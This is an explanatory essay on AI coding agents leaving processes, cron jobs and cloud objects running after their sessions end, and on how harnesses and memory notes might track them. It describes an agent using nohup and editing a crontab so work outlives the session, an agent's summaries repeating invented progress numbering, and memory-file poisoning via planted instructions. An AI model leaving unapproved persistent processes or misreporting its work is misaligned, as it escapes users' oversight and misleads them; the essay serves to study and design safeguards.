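The user linked the processes to the agent by their command lines, which matched commands the agent had run in an earlier session. That session was no longer accessible, so the user couldn't supply its identifier for the bug report. The reply suggested stopping every process whose command line contained "bun test". This works without identifying which session started each process, so it could also stop tests that another session had just begun.

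An orphaned process keeps its process group ID and Unix session ID, even if the processes those IDs came from have exited. Two orphans with the same Unix session ID probably have the same origin, but the ID identifies an agent session only if something recorded which Unix sessions that agent session used. A new shell's job list doesn't help, because it starts empty.

Process IDs are less reliable as a long-term reference because the system reuses them. Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)* states that Linux assigns the lowest free number above the last one it assigned. The numbers climb to a maximum and then start again from the bottom, as they also do after a reboot. If an agent leaves a note that the watcher is process 48213, that number may belong to another program a month later. An agent that trusts the note and runs "kill 48213" could stop something unrelated. Checking the process's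 start time as well as its number avoids most of this risk, and OpenClaw refuses to signal a process whose identity it can't confirm.

A background process can also lose its output. On Linux and macOS, OpenClaw treats an ordinary command as finished when its main process exits, waits up to 250 milliseconds for remaining output, and discards whatever background processes print after that. A small helper keeps reading from the output pipe so that these processes don't die when they write to it. An error message printed an hour later is lost unless the command sent its output to a file.

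A program can keep running after its file is deleted. On Unix, deleting a file removes its name from the directory, but the contents stay on disk until the last process using them closes the file. If someone deletes the testsite directory, the watcher may keep running, although it will probably fail when it next needs something from there. A later session that searches the disk for the script would find nothing. While the process runs, Linux marks the file as deleted in the process's records, and an investigator can often copy out the contents, which would be lost if the process were stopped first.

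### Control groups and containers

A process can leave its process group with a single call to setsid. Linux also has control groups, which the system uses to measure and limit the resources of a set of processes. A new process joins its parent's control group and stays in it when it calls setsid, forks twice or gets a new parent. Systemd can therefore find a user's processes at logout despite nohup and setsid. OpenClaw also uses control groups to stop a durable command and all its descendants. macOS has no control groups, so a process that leaves its process group there can escape OpenClaw's cleanup.

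Containers confine background processes more strictly. A container is an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux it normally has its own process namespace, a separate set of process numbers starting at 1. Process 1 inside the container adopts orphans there, much as the machine's first process does outside. When the container's process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, including any detached with nohup, setsid, disown or a double fork. It uses SIGKILL, a signal that no program can ignore.

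If the watcher's harness had been the first process in a container, the watcher would have ended when the harness exited. But many setups start the container with another program and run the harness inside it, so the harness can exit while the container and the watcher keep running. Even ending the container doesn't affect the storage bucket or files in directories that the container shares with the host.

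Container isolation can also make an investigation harder. Processes on the host are not visible from inside a container, while the container's processes are visible from the host, but under different process IDs. If the watcher runs on the host and the new agent works in a container that shares the host's network, the agent would find port 8080 busy but would not find the process using it in its process list.

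### Inspecting the watcher a week later

In the original example, there is no container and the new agent in billing runs under the same user account. Suppose the machine has not restarted and the old harness gave each command its own Unix session. The agent starts by listing the open ports, for example with "ss -ltnp". The output shows that a Python process (PID 61507) is listening on port 8080. The watcher isn't listed because it has no port of its own.

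The agent then asks ps, the command that lists processes, for the parents. The relevant lines might look like this:

```
  PID   PPID    SID  TTY  STARTED       COMMAND
48213      1  48190  ?    Nov 23 14:02  bash watch.sh
61507  48213  48190  ?    Nov 26 03:17  python3 -m http.server 8080
```

The web server's parent is the watcher, and the watcher's parent is process 1. The watcher started three days before the web server, so it has restarted the server at least once. Both have the Unix session ID 48190, which was the process ID of the shell that the old harness opened. That shell has exited, and the process list doesn't link its ID to an agent.

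Linux provides more detail in a directory for each process under /proc. The entry for 48213 gives the watcher's working directory, testsite, and its full command line. It also shows that the process ignores SIGHUP, which suggests that it was started with nohup. The most useful part may be the environment, a list of named settings that a process receives when it starts and passes on to its children. Claude Code sets CLAUDECODE to 1 in the shells it opens, according to a copy of Anthropic's reference page *Environment variables*, and OpenClaw sets OPENCLAW_SHELL to "exec". Either setting would be good evidence that the watcher came from an agent. The user name in the process list can't establish this, because the agent and the user share an account. But every Claude Code session uses the same value, so it doesn't identify the session.

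Finally, the user's cron table, or crontab, contains the line that restarts the watcher. The line shows a schedule and a command, but not who added it or when. The agent has to check the crontab deliberately, because while the watcher is running, neither the port list nor the watcher's process entry points to cron.

From these checks, the agent can tell that the watcher and the cron job exist and where they are, but not which agent session created them or why. The start time, 14:02 on November 23, is the best lead, since the agent could look for a transcript covering that minute.

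A reboot would weaken even that lead. If the machine had restarted on November 25, the original watcher would have stopped and cron would have launched a new one within ten minutes. The new process would have a later start time and none of the settings that mark an agent's shell. Cron normally starts jobs in the user's home directory, so the working directory might no longer be testsite. An investigator could trace the watcher to cron and still have no evidence that an agent had been involved.

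## The view that a session should own and end what it starts

The agent in billing had to trace a busy port to a process and then to a date. The harness in testsite could have made that unnecessary. It started every command in the session, so it could have kept a list of the resulting processes and stopped them when the session ended. If anything that outlives a session has to be on such a list, later sessions won't have to rediscover it.

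When a harness launches a command, it can already identify the session, directory and preceding user message, so nobody has to infer them later. The harness can also clean up what the agent started even if compaction has removed the record of it from the agent's context.

For this to work, the harness has to find every process a session leaves behind without stopping anyone else's, and people need a way to exempt the jobs they want to keep. OpenClaw's documentation shows how one project approached these problems during 2026.

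### OpenClaw's process registry

In early 2026, the OpenClaw harness kept its list of background commands in memory and lost it on every restart, according to OpenClaw's *Background Exec + Process Tool*. Each agent could see only the commands it had started. The list covered only commands the harness had put in the background, so a script that an ordinary command had launched with nohup would not have been on it. The same page for OpenClaw 2026.5.7 still described this behavior.

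Cleaning up without a reliable list is also risky. OSV's *CVE-2026-27486* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a fault in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.13. Their clean-up code searched the whole machine for command lines that matched a pattern and killed the matching processes without checking that OpenClaw had started them. On a shared machine, it could kill another person's program. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the fault.

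By November 2026, OpenClaw's registry also covered processes that ordinary commands left running, whether through nohup, setsid, disown or a service that detaches itself. The agent receives each process's ID in the command's result, so the ID also appears in the transcript. The agent can list these processes and stop them later. When someone resets or deletes the session, OpenClaw signals the remaining processes to terminate, then kills any still running. It also stops them when its own server stops.

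To find the survivors on Linux, OpenClaw uses a subreaper, a process that adopts orphans in place of process 1. For the watcher, the steps would be:

1. OpenClaw starts a small helper, which registers as a subreaper before it launches anything.
2. The helper starts a shell, which launches the watcher in the background and exits.
3. The kernel makes the helper the watcher's new parent, even if the watcher has moved to another process group or Unix session.
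4. OpenClaw adds the watcher to its registry, and the helper exits without stopping it.

If the command times out or the user cancels it, the helper stops the whole tree of processes instead.

OpenClaw also limits the services an agent can deliberately start in the background to 16 per session and 64 per server. At the limit, new services fail to start, and OpenClaw never stops an older one to make room, so the agent has to look at what is already running and choose what to keep. Processes left by ordinary commands don't count toward these limits, so an agent that relies on nohup can still accumulate any number of them.

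### Durable processes and what the registry remembers

A durable process survives a restart of OpenClaw's server. It runs under the operating system's service manager, either systemd on Linux or launchd on macOS. If neither is available, OpenClaw returns an error when the agent requests a durable process, rather than starting an ordinary one that the agent might wrongly expect to survive.

For each durable process, OpenClaw writes an ownership row in a database on disk. The row holds the process's service name, owning agent and session, working directory, start time, log location and eventually its outcome. After a restart, OpenClaw reads these rows and adopts the processes that are still running, under the same identifiers. If a process finished while the server was down, OpenClaw recovers its exit status. If the process has vanished, OpenClaw records the outcome as unknown and never reruns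 the command by itself. It advises the agent to check for side effects before repeating the work.

Ordinary background commands don't survive a restart, but the agent may receive a notice about them. If a command's exit would normally have prompted the agent to continue, the server sends the conversation a message with the command's identifier and start time when the server next starts. The agent can use these to find the command in its transcript and decide whether to run it again. On Linux, the notice can state that the command stopped, even after a crash. On macOS, or for a command in a container, it may only warn that the command could still be running. Reset or archived sessions get no notice.

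On macOS, a process that has left its process group never enters the registry, so it keeps running after a session reset and after the server stops. OpenClaw could track the watcher as the testsite agent launched it, but not if the agent had launched it with setsid.

The registry is better suited to controlling processes than to auditing them later. The ownership row omits the command's arguments to avoid storing secrets, and after a restart the list shows only a generic summary of the command. Records of finished processes, and the logs of durable ones, expire after 30 minutes by default and three hours at most, so an auditor would still need the transcript the next day.

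An agent can use the registry to list processes from its own session and that session's ancestors, but not from unrelated sessions. This protects one user's work from another user's agent. It also means that a durable process, which keeps running after a session reset, may be missing from the list that a later session checks first.

### Clean-up in Claude Code

Anthropic describes a similar clean-up for background commands in Claude Code. On both macOS and Linux, stopping a background task also stops processes that have detached from the task's shell, including those started under setsid. This goes further than OpenClaw does on macOS, but it applies to commands that Claude Code runs as background tasks, while OpenClaw's registry also covers processes that ordinary commands leave running. The testsite agent launched the watcher from an ordinary command that returned at once, so Anthropic's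 description doesn't clearly cover the watcher.

The main exception is a session that the user sends to the background instead of exiting. According to Anthropic, a separate supervisor program then runs the session without a terminal, and its running shell commands carry over. If the session is idle for about an hour, the supervisor stops the session's process to free resources, but the commands keep running and carry over again when the session resumes. They stop if the user deletes the session.

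As a result, typing /exit in an ordinary session ends the background commands, but in a session that is already in the background it only disconnects the user's terminal, and everything keeps running. A user who confuses the two could leave a server running for days. The session would at least be easy to find, because one screen lists the background sessions from every project. The agent in billing could also run a command that prints the same information for scripts.

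Claude Code also has a tool that, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, schedules a prompt within the current session and restores it if the user resumes the session before the task expires. An agent that used this tool would leave nothing in the user's crontab, but an agent with shell access can still edit the crontab directly, as the one in testsite did.

Docker Agent, another harness, has a simpler rule. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* states that all running jobs end with the session, and none of the agent's five tools for managing jobs can exempt one. This leaves fewer ways for a job to survive by mistake, but a user who wants a server to keep running after the session has to start it some other way.

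Files need different treatment from processes because they are often what the user wanted. Claude Code normally has a background session edit files in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. Deleting the session from the main screen also deletes the worktree that Claude Code made for it, including any uncommitted changes. The equivalent shell command keeps a worktree with uncommitted changes, and Claude Code refuses to delete a session whose worktree has commits that exist nowhere else. To protect the work, Claude Code instructs the agent to commit it before finishing and to push the branch to the remote repository if there is one. This deliberately leaves a lasting remote change so that the local copy can be deleted safely.

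### Throwaway containers and cloud sandboxes

The harness can run the session inside a container or a rented virtual machine and then delete the whole environment. This ends every process inside it and removes the scheduled jobs, shell settings and temporary files stored there, including any that would be missing from a registry. For leftovers on the machine itself, this is the most thorough version of the idea that a session should end what it starts.

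Deleting the environment when a session ends works only if the environment belongs to that session alone. OpenClaw can give a sandbox to a single session, to an agent, or to several sessions that share it. In a shared sandbox, one session's leftovers stay for the others to find, and the harness can't delete the sandbox when that session ends without destroying the other sessions' work.

Remote changes remain after the environment is deleted, and the deletion can make them harder to trace. In the testsite example, the watcher script is the only file that contains the storage bucket's name. If the script existed only inside a container, deleting the container would remove the best clue to why the bucket exists, while the provider continued to charge for it. To clean up the bucket, the harness would have to record its creation and use credentials that still worked to request its deletion from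 the provider.

OpenClaw has an optional proxy through which commands use stored credentials, and it revokes a command's access when the command ends. A process still running after that could make no new changes through the proxy. But the changes it had already made would remain, and some can't be undone. For example, the Philadelphia police had already received the false tip, and Anthropic couldn't change that by deleting the environment that sent it.

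### The 2016 dispute over logging out

The case against automatic clean-up is that people often want a long job to continue after they leave. Linux users argued about this in 2016, when systemd 230 changed the default of its KillUserProcesses setting from "no" to "yes". The new default ended users' processes at logout, even those inside tmux.

Poettering (2016), a systemd developer at Red Hat, defended the change with the example of a bank whose employees share workstations. An employee might leave the company with a program still running, or unknowingly pick up a program that sends spam. Ending all of a user's programs at logout would stop both. Poettering accepted exceptions but wanted an administrator to approve them. He described "a clear lifecycle" for user programs as a first step toward making Unix systems more secure.

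Martinet (2016), in *systemd 230 change*, objected that people who log in to servers to run jobs overnight wouldn't read the release notes and probably wouldn't suspect systemd when a job disappeared. Hoffmann (2016) pointed out that logouts are not always intentional, since a dropped internet connection also ends a remote login. Many people ran their work in screen, a program similar to tmux, so that it would survive a dropped connection. Hoffmann suggested a middle setting that would end stray desktop programs but leave those attached to a terminal running.

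Poettering had already argued that a process should not be spared for ignoring SIGHUP, because any program can do so without permission. Hoffmann agreed that administrators should be able to stop processes from outliving a session, but thought that ignoring the signal still showed what the user wanted. They were partly answering different questions, since Poettering was concerned with who had the authority to keep a process running and Hoffmann with whether the user had meant to.

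The release note that Martinet quoted shows a weakness in the security argument. Users could exempt themselves by turning on lingering, and the new default policy let them do so without a password. A program running under a user's account could presumably do the same. *Systemd Linger* (2026), a blog post by a Linux administrator, describes what seems to be a similar case. After a friend tested several language-model programs on one of the administrator's servers, the friend's account had lingering turned on. The administrator presumed that an install script had done it without asking. Processes on that Debian system survived logout anyway, so the change mainly let the friend's programs start before login.

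Adams (2016) argued that the systemd developers should first give programs a way to register as intended survivors, then add it to screen and tmux, and only then change the default. Fedora's steering committee took a similar position, voting seven to none to require that screen, tmux, nohup and disown work under the new default first (Fedora, 2016). A former administrator in that discussion supported the change for shared computing clusters because junior staff there spent too much time cleaning up leftover processes. A critic complained that when systemd ended a job, the system log did not help the user find the setting responsible.

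Fedora never made the change. The tracking report that Kurik (2016) opened, *KillUserProcesses=yes by default*, shows one part of the work completed, a log entry for leftover processes that systemd had to kill by force. Fedora postponed the rest and closed the report in February 2019. Debian and Gentoo turned the setting off much sooner, both on May 29, 2016. Pitt (2016) made the change for Debian in *Re-disable logind's KillUserProcesses option by default*, and Gilbert (2016) made it for Gentoo in *sys-apps/systemd* to "prevent an influx of complaints from tmux and screen users".

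The disagreement over the default has continued. As of January 2026, systemd's *logind.conf(5)* still gave it as "yes", while Arch Linux's version of systemd's *LOGIND.CONF(5)* gives "no". Leaving processes running after logout has caused problems. In Debian's *Session logout doesn't TERMinate all processes* (2018), a user reported that desktop programs kept running after logout and that Akonadi, a background service for the KDE desktop, was broken at the next login. The administrator in *Systemd Linger* had similar trouble on a machine for inexperienced users, and reduced it by turning KillUserProcesses on.

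I would expect complaints to favor survival whichever default did less harm.

 

People notice the next morning if their overnight job died, but they may never notice a process they forgot about. Gilbert based the Gentoo decision on expected complaints, so it is little evidence of which error is more common or more harmful.

Some of the 2016 arguments also apply differently to agents. One participant in the Fedora discussion took nohup as a clear sign that the user wants a command to continue. When an agent types nohup, the user may never have seen the command or wanted a permanent process. Martinet's worry about unread release notes is less serious for agents, because a harness can describe its durable option in the instructions the model receives every session. Hoffmann's point about dropped connections applies to agents unchanged.

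### Agent jobs that stopped too early

Users of coding agents have run into the same problem. In *How to keep background training processes alive after disconnecting from Antigravity IDE*, xlooslo asked how to keep training jobs running in the background in Google's coding tool after closing a laptop. According to the reply, one of the tool's options shuts down the server and its child processes when the connection drops, to save resources. The recommended workaround was tmux or nohup. In *Preserve Terminal Processes Across Updates/Restarts*, a Cursor user asked for services in the built-in terminal to keep running during updates. The user was told that this was a known limitation and that tmux or screen would avoid it.

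Both replies solve the user's immediate problem by moving the job out of the tool's control. The ClawHub add-on *OpenClaw Tmux Persistent Process* also recommends this, warning that OpenClaw can kill background programs without notice and advising tmux for any command that might take longer than two minutes. The page promotes its own add-on and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often programs are lost this way. But an agent that followed the advice would create many processes that outlive their sessions, most of them for jobs that needed only a few more minutes.

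The add-on may also work less reliably with OpenClaw's newer registry. On Linux, OpenClaw tracks services that detach themselves and stops them on reset, which includes a tmux server started by the agent's command. But if a tmux server is already running, it becomes the parent of the new program, and OpenClaw's subreaper has no descendant to adopt. The same instruction could therefore produce a registered or an unregistered process, depending on whether a tmux server was already running.

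A job that runs outside the harness can also stop being useful. *Agent background shell for monitored loops dies before first sleep interval fires* describes an hourly task in Cursor. A background shell was supposed to sleep for an hour and then print a line that would wake the agent, but it exited after a few minutes. A copy started with nohup kept sleeping, but Cursor wasn't watching its output, so it could never wake the agent and would have stayed on the machine as another leftover process.

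Sometimes the user can't tell whether a stop was deliberate. Mercer, in *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?*, discusses a report from a macOS user whose background tasks received a termination signal after almost exactly 30 minutes. Anthropic documents a rule that Claude Code stops background tasks when memory is critically low and the session has been idle for at least 30 minutes, but the matching time doesn't establish the cause. Mercer suggests checking the documented clean-up rules first, then running essential jobs under a supervisor outside Claude Code. A message naming the rule responsible would have explained the stop. Fedora's critic wanted similar information from the system log.

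### The watcher under each design

Suppose the testsite session had run in OpenClaw on Linux and the user had reset it before leaving, or had run in a container that the harness then deleted. The leftovers would have fared as follows:

| Leftover | After an OpenClaw session reset | After deletion of a throwaway container |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watcher and web server | Stopped, but cron starts them again within ten minutes | Gone |
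| Cron line | Still there | Gone, if the agent added it inside the container |
| Start-up file edit | Still there | Gone, unless the container shares the user's home directory |
| Storage bucket | Still there | Still there, without the script that explained it |

When the cron line restarts the watcher, the new process descends from cron rather than from a command that OpenClaw ran, so OpenClaw's process registry has no record of it. The new process also lacks the marks of an agent's shell, as it does after a reboot. A registry that covers only processes therefore needs to be paired with a record of whatever can restart them.

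If the user had closed the chat without resetting the session, OpenClaw would have left the watcher running. The watcher would have been in the registry, but the new agent wouldn't have seen it there because its session in billing is unrelated to the one in testsite. The agent would again have had to inspect ports and parent processes.

Stopping the watcher would also have gone against the user's request to keep the site running. It would have been better to start the watcher as a durable process and leave out the cron line, although the site would then have gone down at the next reboot. A week later, the agent in billing would have found a process under a service name beginning with "openclaw-proc". The matching ownership row would have listed the session, the directory and the start time, and the agent could have found the request in the transcript, if it still existed. That would answer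 all four questions for the watcher, but the start-up file and the bucket would be as obscure as before.

### What would settle the dispute

Poettering and Martinet argued from examples, and the reports from agent users are examples too. Choosing a default requires knowing how many surviving processes people want. Suppose that, in a given number of sessions, *w* survivors are wanted and *u* are unwanted. Let *K* be the average cost of ending a wanted job and *L* the average cost of leaving an unwanted one. Ending everything by default is then better when

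*uL* > *wK*.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 sessions leave behind 100 unwanted processes that waste 10 minutes each and 20 wanted ones that would lose someone two hours each if ended. Leaving everything running would waste 1,000 minutes, while ending everything would waste 2,400, even though five out of six of the processes were unwanted. An easy way to exempt wanted jobs would change the result by reducing *w*, the number of wanted jobs that the default ends by mistake.

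A harness maker could measure most of this. A registry like OpenClaw's already lists the jobs still running when a session ends, so the harness could ask a sample of users which ones they want to keep, and ask again a week later. Randomly assigning whether the harness ends these jobs by default would show how often people restart jobs it ended and how often they later stop jobs it left running. The harness maker would also need to count processes from outside the harness, as the MemMux experiment did, because the registry doesn't include processes it has lost track of.

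They should also record how often agents request exemptions. If agents made nearly every background job durable, the default would have little effect, and the ownership rows would fill with processes that nobody had decided to keep.

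## The view that each session should leave notes for the next

A process registry doesn't store the reason for a process, and it has no entry for the start-up file edit or the storage bucket in testsite. While the agent was making those changes, its context held the user's request and the name of everything it had just created. On this view, the agent should write this information down while it is still in context, somewhere the next session's agent will look.

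Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A few lines of handover could save the next engineer hours of investigating. A note can cover any kind of leftover, including one on a remote service, and reading it takes far less work than reading a long transcript. The note may also last longer than the transcript. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the agent's memory files until someone edits or deletes them.

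A note helps only if the agent writes it and a later session reads it. Existing products handle both steps in different ways.

### Who writes the notes and when they load

| Kind of memory | Who writes it | What a new session loads | What it tends to omit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | Mostly people | The whole file | Anything nobody thought to add |
| Claude Code's automatic memory | The agent | The start of an index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB | Whatever the agent could work out from the code |
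| OpenClaw's MEMORY.md | A background job, or the agent at the user's request | The file, cut short if it is too long | Facts that sessions rarely look up |
| OpenClaw's daily notes | The agent | At most today's and yesterday's | Anything the agent didn't think worth noting |
| Progress files and Git commits | The agent, as it finishes each piece of work | Whatever the harness tells the agent to read | Changes outside the project |
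| Searchable memory | The agent or the harness | Nothing until a search | Passages that don't match the search |

Instruction files are plain text that the harness puts into the context when a session starts. Several coding agents share the AGENTS.md format, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with such a file. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md instead and ignores AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md imports or links to it, so a note that Codex leaves in AGENTS.md may never reach a Claude Code session in the same directory. Claude Code also strips certain comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it. Human maintainers can read a note in one of those comments, but the agent won't see it unless it opens the file.

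Claude Code's automatic memory consists of notes that the agent writes for itself. Anthropic lists four kinds: facts about the user, corrections from the user, project decisions and deadlines, and pointers to outside resources such as an issue tracker. Each note has its own file, and only its one-line index entry loads at the start of a session. The agent skips anything it can derive from the code, including file paths and debugging fixes. An older version of Anthropic's page listed build commands and debugging insights among the things the agent saved.

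Leaving what the code already shows out of the notes saves space, but it works badly for artifacts left behind by earlier sessions. An agent working in testsite could learn about the watcher by reading watch.sh, but an agent working in billing would have no reason to open the testsite directory.

According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent writes running observations into a daily file and keeps lasting facts in MEMORY.md. A scheduled job called "dreaming" copies selected items from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, taking into account how often sessions have retrieved an item and how varied their searches were. A fact that many sessions need will be copied, but a note about a forgotten storage bucket probably won't be, because nobody has searched for it.

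According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, sessions started by cron, by the regular heartbeat check or by another agent produce no candidates for long-term memory. This keeps repetitive system messages out of MEMORY.md, but an artifact left by an unattended session is also less likely to be recorded in long-term memory than one created while a user was present.

Progress files are more systematic. In Anthropic's harness for long projects, an initializer agent first sets up the files that later sessions will need. According to AI Engineer's notes from a 2026 conference, these are a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository (which stores each version of the project with a message) and a start-up script. A coding agent then implements one feature at a time and leaves an updated record for the next session. The feature list shows which features pass their tests.

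These files matter more when a harness deliberately clears the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company added context resets to the harness. A Git commit can preserve the code and the reason for a change across a reset. But the cron line, the start-up file and the bucket are outside the repository, so the commit would not record them unless the agent described them in the commit message.

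With searchable memory, a session doesn't have to load every note. A model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It converts the search query in the same way and returns the closest matches. OpenClaw combines this with ordinary keyword matching, which helps with exact strings such as "8080". It then multiplies the relevance score by an importance weight and by a factor that halves every 30 days:

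score = relevance × importance × 2^(−days/30)

A week-old note keeps about 85% of its score and a 90-day-old note keeps 12.5%. Someone investigating an old bucket is therefore searching for a note that the formula has already ranked lower.

### Notes that exist but don't load

Each of these systems limits which notes a session receives, because loading everything would fill the context with irrelevant text. Claude Code loads instruction files from the working directory and every directory above it. It loads a subdirectory's files when the agent reads something in it. A session in billing gets no instruction files from testsite if the two are in the same parent directory.

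Automatic memory is kept separately for each Git repository or, outside Git, for each project directory. It stays on one machine, so a cloud session can't access it. The main session's notes also don't normally load into subagents, the helper agents that the main session can delegate work to.

OpenClaw's daily notes become harder to find within days. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether recent notes load automatically. According to the overview page, today's and yesterday's notes load after a plain reset, but according to the architecture page, they load only on recall. Either way, a session a week later would have to search for the notes.

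OpenClaw can also insert a note from MEMORY.md when a message matches the note's trigger phrase, such as "port 8080". But a note written during work in a Git repository carries a project tag, and OpenClaw inserts it this way only if that repository has been active in the current session. If testsite were a repository, OpenClaw would not insert a note tagged with its name during a session in billing, even if the user's question matched the trigger.

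OpenClaw uses the tag so that a workaround from one codebase does not affect work in another. This makes sense for build commands and coding conventions. But a port, a cron table or a shell setting belongs to the whole machine or user account, so the user may notice a conflict in a different project from the one that caused it.

### Tests of context files

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether context files help agents solve programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects that had no context files, and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files. Four combinations of harness and model attempted each task without a context file and with a model-generated one. For the 138 tasks, the agents also tried the developers' files. A task counted as solved if all its tests passed.

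The generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23% on the two sets.

The agents read the context files and generally followed them. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. But project overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, spent extra steps finding and rereading context files that were already in its context.

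Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the agent received the information. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all drawn from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, which gave 288 usable runs in total.

| Information given to the agent | Claude Code success rate | Codex success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
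| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full AGENTS.md file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are consistent with chance, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. Khatri estimates that it had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement, and that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. In the nearly successful runs that Khatri examined, the agents failed because of faulty design or incorrect code, not because they lacked a fact about the project.

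One result is more relevant to leftover artifacts. The file for a project called opshin included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the full file, and 1.67 times with the topic files. The comparison covers only a few tasks, and Khatri found it after the planned analysis, so it is suggestive at best. Still, a warning about slow tests resembles a warning about a watcher, because both give the agent a specific fact it would otherwise waste time learning.

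I don't read either study as evidence against notes about leftovers. Both measured whether general guidance helps agents write correct code, but being good at writing code doesn't let an agent infer who asked for a storage bucket. A direct test would have one session create processes, scheduled jobs and remote objects, then have another session, with or without notes, find and explain them. It would also count the unrelated things the second session deleted by mistake.

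The nearest existing proposal may be an evaluation protocol in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks. The protocol scores whether an agent changes and recovers stored information correctly, instead of scoring only its answers. Ding and colleagues also say that changes to outside services should remain traceable to the records that authorized them. Across 435 works, they found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to controlling, recovering or discarding it.

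Leftover files can also interfere with such experiments. *EA-Graph* (2026), which tests notes tied to the contents of the files they describe, excluded one of its simulated projects because the template contained files from an earlier process.

### Agents that don't write or read notes

The most direct objection is that agents often don't use memory unless something makes them. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, tested this with Claude Code on a feature for Apache Camel, a large open-source project. In five runs with memory tools and an empty store, the agent wrote at most one note per run, although the project's instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, Saha put four useful notes in the store beforehand, and the agent worked for 114 turns without looking at them.

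Saha proposes having the harness deliver the notes. In two further runs, it inserted a short list of notes at the start and a warning about a particular file when the agent first opened it. Both deliveries worked, and the agent then began to use the memory tools itself. A size limit on the initial list left out one of the four notes.

A second experiment tested delivery over a much longer session. Saha gave a smaller model ten facts once and then forced repeated compaction. With no memory store, 106 of 108 summaries contained none of the facts. When the harness delivered the facts from a store after each compaction, all ten arrived all 138 times. Saha built the tool under test and ran each condition once, so the results are stronger evidence that delivery can work than of how often it would.

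Delivering notes to the next session also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. All 12 of Saha's graded runs on the Camel task passed the tests, with or without notes. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested automatic reminders with Gemma 4 31B, a relatively small model. After each compaction, the harness reinserted the last finding from an agent that had explored the code. The reminders made no measurable difference to how many tasks the model solved. The paper also cites a benchmark in which 11 of 12 pairings of a model and a memory system did no better than the same model without memory.

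For leftovers, getting the agent to write the note is the harder part. Saha supplied the notes and did not test whether an agent could write good ones. OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information just before compaction, but a short session such as the one in testsite would end before compaction. OpenClaw can also index old transcripts for later searches, which doesn't depend on the agent deciding to write a note. However, the index excludes the output of finished commands and the automatic notices that a background process was lost.

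### Notes that become wrong

A correct note can become wrong when someone deletes the bucket or moves the directory it describes. For most memory files, Claude Code records when the agent last wrote to them, which helps a reader judge a note's age but not whether it is still true. Saha's tool can link a note to a file and attach a warning if that file has changed. In the Camel runs, the agent replaced a note that its own work had made obsolete.

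A file check can't establish whether a cron line or a remote bucket still exists. The simplest remedy is to include a way to check in the note, such as the command that lists scheduled jobs. The next session can then run one command to find out whether the note is outdated. An agent that trusted an outdated note without checking might stop the wrong process.

A note can also be wrong when it is written, because it repeats any mistake in the agent's report of its own work. In Saha's long experiment, the work had sixteen phases covering 64 files. After many compactions, the agent was referring to "Phase 52: Files 203–206", and the summaries repeated the invented numbering. A note written at that point would have given the next session a precise but false account.

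Old notes accumulate unless someone removes them, so a memory file can itself become an unwanted leftover. A stale note is easy to delete once found, but a session that removes a bucket may not have access to the notes of the session that created it.

### Notes that lose their source

After several rounds of summarizing, a line such as "testsite uploads logs to cloud storage" may be all that remains. A reader can't tell whether the user stated this, the agent inferred it, or it came from a web page. Ding and colleagues warn that summarizing can also remove the exact identifier that a later action needs, which in this example would be the bucket's name.

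OpenClaw stores source information separately from the text. Its database labels each indexed passage as coming from the owner, the agent, the system or an untrusted source, and the model can't change the label by writing something in a note. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that when dreaming merges entries, the result keeps links to all the sessions they came from. These links would help an auditor trace a short note back to the original conversations.

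Handwritten notes and direct edits by the agent may lack session links, and OpenClaw can't fully track changes made through shell commands. An agent that added a line about the watcher to MEMORY.md could therefore leave a useful note with no reliable link to its session. It could include a session identifier in the note, but anyone who can edit the file could change the identifier.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the original record unchanged and deriving notes from it, each with its source attached. If a summary omits the bucket's name, someone can then write a better one from the original, which would be impossible if the only copy had been rewritten. The notes are a convenient guide to the evidence, but somebody still has to preserve the evidence itself.

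### Notes planted by someone else

A memory file can carry an attack from one session to the next. If an agent saves a malicious instruction from a web page or an email, later sessions may load it without the context that would have made it look suspicious. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and the harmful action may come much later.

OpenClaw limits this by not automatically promoting untrusted material into MEMORY.md, however often sessions retrieve it. The agent can still find the material by searching, but it comes with a warning about its source. After a tool returns content labeled as coming from the network, OpenClaw treats the agent's messages as untrusted until the user's next message. Some tools, including those that read local files, don't add this label, so malicious text in a downloaded file could escape the rule.

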